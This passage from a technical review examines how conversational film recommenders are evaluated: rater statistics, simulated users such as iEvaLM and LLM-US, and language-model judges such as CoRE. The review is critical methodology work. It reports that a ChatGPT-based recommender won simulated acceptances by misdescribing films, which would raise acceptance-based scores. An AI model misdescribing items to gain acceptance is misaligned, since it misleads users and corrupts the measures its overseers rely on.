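These effects may not be real, either, because the model seems to have grouped the ratings by system instead of by person. If so, it treated all 18 ratings from one person as independent evidence about effects such as that of gender.

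If $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person, the true variance of an estimate for a rater trait, such as gender, is larger by a factor of about $1 + 17\rho$. With a $\rho$ of just 0.05, the effects of gender and education are no longer significant at the 5% level. With a $\rho$ of 0.10, the effect of film knowledge is no longer significant either. The effect of naming films is much safer, because the same person rated both replies that name films and replies that don't, and the estimate is more than six times its standard error.

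One row in the results table supports the suspicion about the grouping. It lists the effect of "algorithmic differences" as 0.000 with a standard error of 0.003 and marks it as highly significant, which is impossible for an effect so much smaller than its error. The standard error is also far too small for a comparison of two systems: the one for gender, which also has two values, is 0.068. The row looks like the variance between groups, which the study's statistics package prints below the coefficients. If so, the study has no estimate of the difference between KBRD and CRB-CRS after accounting for the other factors.

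The interaction effects are even harder to interpret. Manzoor and colleagues report that people with chatbot experience expect more informative replies, and they advise designers to give these users more information. They describe a chart in which experienced users' ratings rise with the number of films named. But the coefficient for the interaction between chatbot experience and informativeness is −0.48. If experience is coded as 1 and no experience as 0, as is usual, each film named raised inexperienced users' ratings by about 0.44 points and had almost no effect on experienced users' ratings. The opposite coding would fit their interpretation, but they don't state which they used.

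The same problem affects their finding about age. They conclude that older people dislike longer dialogues, but the coefficient for age combined with the stage of the dialogue is positive (0.10). If higher numbers mean older people and later stages, older raters gave higher scores late in a dialogue. They also report that people aged 18 to 25 were especially pleased with replies in long dialogues. Only six participants were that young, and about 14% of the situations came from long dialogues, so that finding probably rests on about eight situations.

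They also conclude that women need informative replies more than men do, although the interaction between gender and informativeness wasn't significant (0.14, standard error 0.11). None of these patterns is a sound basis for designing a system. The first step in checking whether they hold would be to publish how each variable was coded and rerun the model with one group per person.

### What a sound study needs

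The right design depends on whether the goal is to compare systems or judge individual dialogues. For comparing systems, the number of dialogue situations matters most. If ratings vary as much as they did in the 2021 crowdworker experiments, a study needs about 1,100 situations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.16 points, which was CRB-CRS's lead over KBRD. It needs only about 65 to detect ChatGPT's lead of 0.66 over CRB-CRS. These figures assume the ratings are independent, so a study in which each person rates many situations needs to include a term for the rater in its analysis and may need more raters.

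A pilot with a few dozen dialogues and several raters per dialogue gives a rough estimate of $R_1$, which the formula converts into the number of raters needed to judge individual dialogues. The figures of 7 and 22 raters come from dialogues between people about films and may be too high for machine dialogues that vary more in quality.

Researchers can check raters by including replies of known quality, such as a human recommender's reply and a deliberately bad one, without labeling them. The ratings show how much of the scale the raters use and whether they can tell good from bad. If raters agree poorly even on these replies, the problem is with the raters or the question. If they agree on these but not on the systems' replies, the systems are probably too similar for the raters to tell apart.

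Researchers should also ask few questions, or give different questions to different raters when they want to know how two qualities relate. They should publish every individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater, because this raw data can quickly settle the doubts about the zeros of 2026 and the groups of 2023.

Outside raters are best suited to questions they can answer from the transcript, such as whether the system ignored a question, repeated a film or offered a horror film to someone who asked for a comedy. The person who had the conversation is best placed to judge trust, rapport and the feeling of being in control. Researchers who have to use outside raters for these can first compare their ratings with users' own verdicts on the same conversations. The *CRS Arena* conversations are suitable because users clicked "satisfied" or "frustrated" and crowdworkers later rated the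 same dialogues.

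## Simulated users and language models as judges

Müller and colleagues needed more than 100 crowdworkers to rate 200 dialogues properly, and every new version of a system produces new dialogues to rate. Software is far cheaper. In their 2025 study, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated 10,003 ReDial dialogues on the 18 dimensions of CRS-Que in about 18 hours for $0.76. One human rating per dialogue would have cost about £4,200 at the rate the group later paid crowdworkers.

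With randomness switched off, a language model also gives nearly the same answer each time it judges the same dialogue. A change in the score therefore reflects a change in the system, but any mistake the model makes recurs.

Researchers use software in place of people at two points. A user simulator plays the seeker and talks to the CRS, and a language-model judge scores the finished dialogue. Some studies use both. In those studies, an unrealistic simulator makes the result unreliable even if the judge is good, because the judge is scoring conversations that real people would not have.

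### iEvaLM

Wang and colleagues built their simulator, iEvaLM, in 2023 because ChatGPT (then gpt-3.5-turbo) had done unexpectedly badly in the offline test, where nobody could answer its questions. iEvaLM lets another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer them:

1. The program takes a recorded dialogue and writes the reference films into the simulator's instructions as the seeker's preference.
2. If the system asks something, the simulator replies with information about the target film. If the system recommends films, the simulator responds positively when the target is on the list and negatively when it isn't.
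3. The conversation ends when the system names a target film, or after five rounds.

Wang and colleagues tried this with free conversation and with a stricter format, in which the system could only recommend or ask about fixed attributes such as genre. These are the Recall@10 figures on ReDial:

| System | Offline test | Free conversation | Fixed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.169 | 0.198 | 0.196 |
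| BARCOR | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| UniCRS | 0.215 | 0.317 | 0.238 |
| ChatGPT | 0.174 | 0.440 | 0.536 |

(Their introduction gives ChatGPT's score as 0.570, which matches neither column.)

ChatGPT was level with KBRD in the offline test but far ahead of every other system in the simulation. KBRD had the same five rounds and gained only three points, so extra attempts alone don't explain ChatGPT's gain. Live users of *CRS Arena* later liked the ChatGPT-based systems best too, so on this point the simulation was a better guide than the offline test.

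However, the format of the conversation can change the ranking. On OpenDialKG, UniCRS scored higher than BARCOR in free conversation (0.538 to 0.458) but lower with fixed attributes (0.393 to 0.423).

The main objection to iEvaLM is that the simulated seeker is told the target film. Bernard and Balog call this often unrealistic and add that the simulator may leak the title. Even without a leak, each of the seeker's answers is a clue to that film. A simulated seeker with *Moon* in its instructions rejects *Solaris*, even if *Solaris* fits everything the seeker has said. iEvaLM therefore still accepts only one right answer, as the offline test does, and makes that answer easier to guess.

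Wang and colleagues compared the simulator with people. Five annotators and the simulator each talked to the four systems on 100 cases from ReDial, and both ranked the systems in the same order. The annotators' Recall@10 figures were 0.03 to 0.10 higher. But the annotators received the same instructions as the simulator, including the target film. The comparison shows that the simulator can replace a person who is pretending to want a given film, which is much easier than replacing a person who wants something to watch.

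In another check, two annotators compared the simulator's messages with those of the crowdworkers who played the seekers in ReDial. Over several turns, they found the simulator more natural in 35% of pairs and the crowdworker more natural in 17%, with the rest tied. This is a good result for fluency but less reassuring for realism, because a CRS also has to handle seekers who have no particular preference.

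### Simulated seekers with tastes instead of a target

*CONCEPT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gave its simulator a set of genres to look for instead of a title, and counted any film that covered all of them as a success. It also gave each simulated seeker an age group and one of twelve dispositions suggested by ChatGPT, such as boredom or curiosity. GPT-3.5 played all the seekers in 6,720 conversations with four systems.

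On ReDial, the simulated seekers accepted a film from the ChatGPT-based system in 70.8% of conversations, while none of the other three systems exceeded 1.5%. On OpenDialKG, however, 75.1% of the films accepted from the ChatGPT-based system didn't match the seeker's genres, because the system had described them inaccurately. The simulator couldn't detect these errors because its instructions were to act as if it knew little about the films and to rely on the recommender for information.

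A real seeker might have seen the film or looked it up, so the 75.1% probably overstates how often a false description would mislead people. Still, a system can raise any score that counts acceptances, including reward-per-dialogue-length, by misdescribing its films, and a real user may not find out until they are watching the film.

The 70.8% average acceptance rate also depends heavily on the simulated seekers' dispositions. Acceptance ranged from 13% for bored seekers to 100% for those full of anticipation. The average weights all twelve dispositions equally, though nobody knows how common each is among real users.

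The gap between the systems was much smaller with live users. In *CRS Arena*, the share of satisfied users was about 15 points lower for BARCOR's ReDial version than for ChatGPT's, whereas in the simulation BARCOR's acceptance rate was 69 points lower. Satisfaction and acceptance are different measures, and few real users insist on three genres at once, but the contrast suggests that these simulated seekers exaggerate the differences between systems.

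Simulation is better suited to tests that nobody could run with people, such as repeating a conversation with only the wording changed. Huang and colleagues replayed conversations with the seeker's message reworded but its meaning unchanged, and the ChatGPT-based system recommended different films about 48% of the time.

### Two simulators against real users

Bernard and Balog tested two simulators on the nine *CRS Arena* systems and compared them with people who had used the systems for their own purposes. ABUS is rule-driven and keeps an agenda of what the seeker still wants to say or find out. It uses a language model only to interpret messages and phrase its own. LLM-US relies entirely on a language model, which at each turn first chooses whether to continue or to give up because the conversation isn't making progress, then writes the next message. Both simulators use Mistral NeMo, a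 model with 12 billion parameters.

Each simulated seeker starts with a goal, such as a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman, and a list of things to ask about it, such as the plot and the director. Any film that meets the conditions satisfies the goal. Bernard and Balog generated 200 conversations for each pairing of simulator and system and scored the conversations by reward-per-dialogue-length, the number of accepted films per turn.

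| System | Satisfied real users | LLM-US | ABUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenDialKG | 52.3% | 0.074 | – |
| ChatGPT, ReDial | 45.3% | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| BARCOR, ReDial | 29.8% | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| BARCOR, OpenDialKG | 14.5% | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| UniCRS, ReDial | 10.2% | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| KBRD, ReDial | 8.1% | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| CRB-CRS, ReDial | 7.9% | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| UniCRS, OpenDialKG | 4.8% | 0.028 | 0.091 |
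| KBRD, OpenDialKG | 1.7% | 0.000 | 0.298 |

Neither simulator reproduced the users' ranking well. Kendall's tau was 0.37 for LLM-US and 0.14 for ABUS. Bernard and Balog conclude that LLM-US is better, but ABUS crashed with the ChatGPT system that users liked best, so the two taus don't cover the same systems. LLM-US ranked that system first, which raised its tau. On the eight systems that both simulators tested, LLM-US has a tau of 0.18 in the table, almost the same as ABUS.

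The two simulators also failed differently. LLM-US ranked the ChatGPT systems highest but had almost no success with the other seven. It ordered nine pairs of those seven as users did and eleven the other way round. ABUS ranked KBRD's OpenDialKG version first, although users had ranked it last. Without that system, ABUS ordered 16 of 21 pairs as users did. But its scores were far too high, missing the real users' scores by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.015 for LLM-US. Even 0.015 is a large error, because the real scores averaged only 0.018.

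Bernard and Balog consider LLM-US a workable way to compare versions of the same system, and report that it ordered such versions correctly except for UniCRS. Their table contains a second exception. Users clearly preferred BARCOR's ReDial version, but LLM-US scored it slightly below the OpenDialKG version (0.009 to 0.011). LLM-US therefore ordered only two of the four pairs correctly, no better than chance. Both misses were by only 0.002, so it may be fairer to say that LLM-US did not distinguish the versions in those pairs, but that still would not help a developer choose between the two BARCOR versions.

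The bottom half of the users' ranking was too noisy for any simulator to match closely, but placing BARCOR's ReDial version second to last is harder to excuse. Bernard and Balog recommend having people check any simulation result, because the conclusions vary so much with the choice of simulator.

### Frameworks for scoring finished dialogues

A language-model judge needs instructions on what to score. CONCEPT divides the qualities of a CRS into six abilities:

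- quality of the recommendations
- reliability
- cooperation
- social awareness
- identity (behaving as a recommender and not as a salesperson)
- coordination (serving different kinds of users equally well)

Programs compute some of these, such as the share of recommended films that don't exist. GPT-3.5 scores the others from 1 to 5, using detailed criteria that ChatGPT drafted and people refined.

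*Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents CoRE, a framework meant to produce a single overall score. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the work on KBRD.) In the first of its two stages, a language model scores each dialogue from 0 to 4 on twelve factors in four groups: the system's actions in the dialogue, its language, the recommended items, and how well the text and the items fit together. For example, a dialogue starts with 4 points for coherence and loses one for each reply that doesn't match what the user was trying to do.

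In the second stage, GPT-4o-mini plays four roles: an ordinary user, a film expert, a linguist and an expert in human-computer interaction. Each role receives the scores for three of the factors and rates how likely it would be to use the system, from 0 to 100. The roles then read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings, for up to four rounds. The final score is the average of their ratings.

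Researchers have checked these judges and several others against people in very different ways:

| Judge | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iEvaLM's persuasiveness score | 2 annotators, 100 explanations from ChatGPT | top mark for 94%, against 89% from people |
| CONCEPT | 2 raters, 120 dialogues with the ChatGPT-based system | correlation of 0.61 |
| CoRE | 10 raters, 80 dialogues with four systems, one rating each | rank correlation of 0.70 |
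| GPT-4.1 nano on ReDial | none | – |
| FACE | 109 crowdworkers, 467 dialogues between people and nine systems | higher correlation than iEvaLM |
| DREAMS | 10 annotators, 50 dialogues with DREAMS | "strong alignment" with the majority |

iEvaLM's check is the weakest because it compares only the overall shares of each mark. If the model and the annotators had each given out top marks at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 84% of the explanations. In the CoRE study, a persuasiveness score of the same kind had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's overall ratings.

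CONCEPT's correlation of 0.61 is better than it looks, because the two raters agreed only moderately with each other (alpha = 0.41). If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of the two has a reliability of about 0.58, and even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.76. Huang and colleagues also cite the result as evidence that the judge, ChatGPT, doesn't favour its own text, but the check couldn't test this because every dialogue came from a ChatGPT-based system. If the judge had added a point to every score, the correlation would be the same.

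This problem is worse in CoRE, where GPT-4o-mini was the simulated seeker, the best-scoring system and all four judges. Its human check did cover all four systems, and CoRE's correlation with human judgments was 0.70, far above the 0.14 for Recall@1. However, the systems differed greatly in quality, so a judge could get a good correlation just by telling ChatGPT's dialogues from KBRD's. Calculating the correlation separately for each system would be a harder test.

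The debate between the four roles added little. Averaging the twelve scores from a single model gave a correlation of up to 0.68. With 80 dialogues, each of these figures is uncertain by about 0.06. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that having one model play every role limits the range of opinion.

*Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems*, the paper on DREAMS, gives its judge the narrower task of marking errors in each reply. This is sensible because errors are easier to define than overall quality. But the judge was checked only on DREAMS dialogues, so the check can't show whether it is equally strict with competing systems.

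### What agreement with human labels proves

Müller and colleagues showed that a single person's rating of a ReDial dialogue is mostly noise. This noise normally makes a model look like a worse judge than it is, because a model that has never seen the ratings can match their random errors only by luck. The researchers are therefore only partly right to infer that a model which matches single ratings "likely overfits to noise".

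Researchers who use human ratings to choose a judge risk overfitting to those ratings. For each of the twelve factors, Chen and colleagues compared ten models, picked the one that agreed best with the 80 human ratings, and used it to score the systems. With so few ratings, some of the chosen models probably agreed best by chance. *FACE* describes a safer procedure. Its developers tuned the judge's instructions on rated ReDial dialogues between people, then tested the judge on separate conversations between people and systems. The ratings for that test were also more consistent than ReDial's, except, according to *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, on how much the system aroused the user's interest.

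Noisy ratings also make it hard to tell whether one judge is better than another. If a single rating in the CoRE study had a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.71, and CoRE's 0.70 would be close to that limit. If the reliability were 0.7, the limit would be 0.84, leaving room for improvement. Each dialogue had only one rater, so the study can't distinguish these cases. Rating noise may be why larger models hardly did better. The small Llama 3 model scored 0.64 and the large one 0.68, while the largest Qwen 3 model scored slightly below the smallest.

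The models agreed least with people on novelty and diversity. No model's weighted kappa was above 0.35 on either, whereas the best reached about 0.7 on naturalness and proactiveness. CoRE defines novelty by how unfamiliar a film is to the user, so each human rater probably relied on the films they happened to know. The low agreement on novelty may therefore be due as much to the question as to the models.

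The average correlation between two factors was also higher for the model judges (0.28) than for the human raters (0.22). This doesn't prove that models have a stronger halo effect, because random errors in the human ratings weaken these correlations. In an extreme case, the smallest version of Llama 3 ranked the four systems almost identically on all twelve factors, so its twelve scores contained little more information than one.

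Agreement between the judge and human raters has a more basic limit. The people who rated the CoRE dialogues were outsiders and the seeker was a program, so nobody in the study wanted a film. Even a perfect match would show only that the judge can replace an outside reader of simulated conversations.

### Reporting an experience

When GPT-4.1 nano gives a ReDial dialogue a 4 for trust, one of the CRS-Que dimensions, it is predicting the rating the seeker would have given rather than reporting its own experience, because it took no part in the dialogue. A crowdworker who reads the transcript is also predicting, but has experience of slow chatbots and bad films.

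Müller and colleagues recommend treating a model as one more outside rater, whose scores need averaging and checking like a person's. Averaging helps less with models than with people, because rerunning a model with randomness off repeats its errors, and different models may share errors learned from similar text. A model does have an advantage over a crowd, since a single model can rate every dialogue. Its harshness or leniency then affects all systems alike, as long as it doesn't favour text like its own.

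A model's predicted ratings can still be useful if they are accurate, which researchers can test. GPT-4.1 nano's ReDial scores have not been tested this way, and the 2025 study leaves the comparison with people to future work. Some of that work would now be easy, because the group has since published its crowdworkers' ratings on the same dimensions. Having the model rate the same 200 dialogues would cost about a cent and a half at the 2025 price. This would show how well the model's ratings match those of outside readers, but not how well they match those of seekers.

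The *CRS Arena* conversations allow a more direct test, in which a judge reads each one and predicts the user's own verdict. Most users ended up frustrated, so the test would have to correct for the fact that a judge could score well by always predicting frustration. Some of the frustration also can't be detected from the text, because a transcript without timestamps doesn't show slow replies.

A test like this should use current models. The studies with published figures used text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, Mistral NeMo, GPT-4o-mini and others of similar age, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their correlations are a poor guide to how well a simulator or judge could do today. No published study appears to have compared a current frontier model, as simulator or judge, with the judgments of people who had used a CRS themselves.
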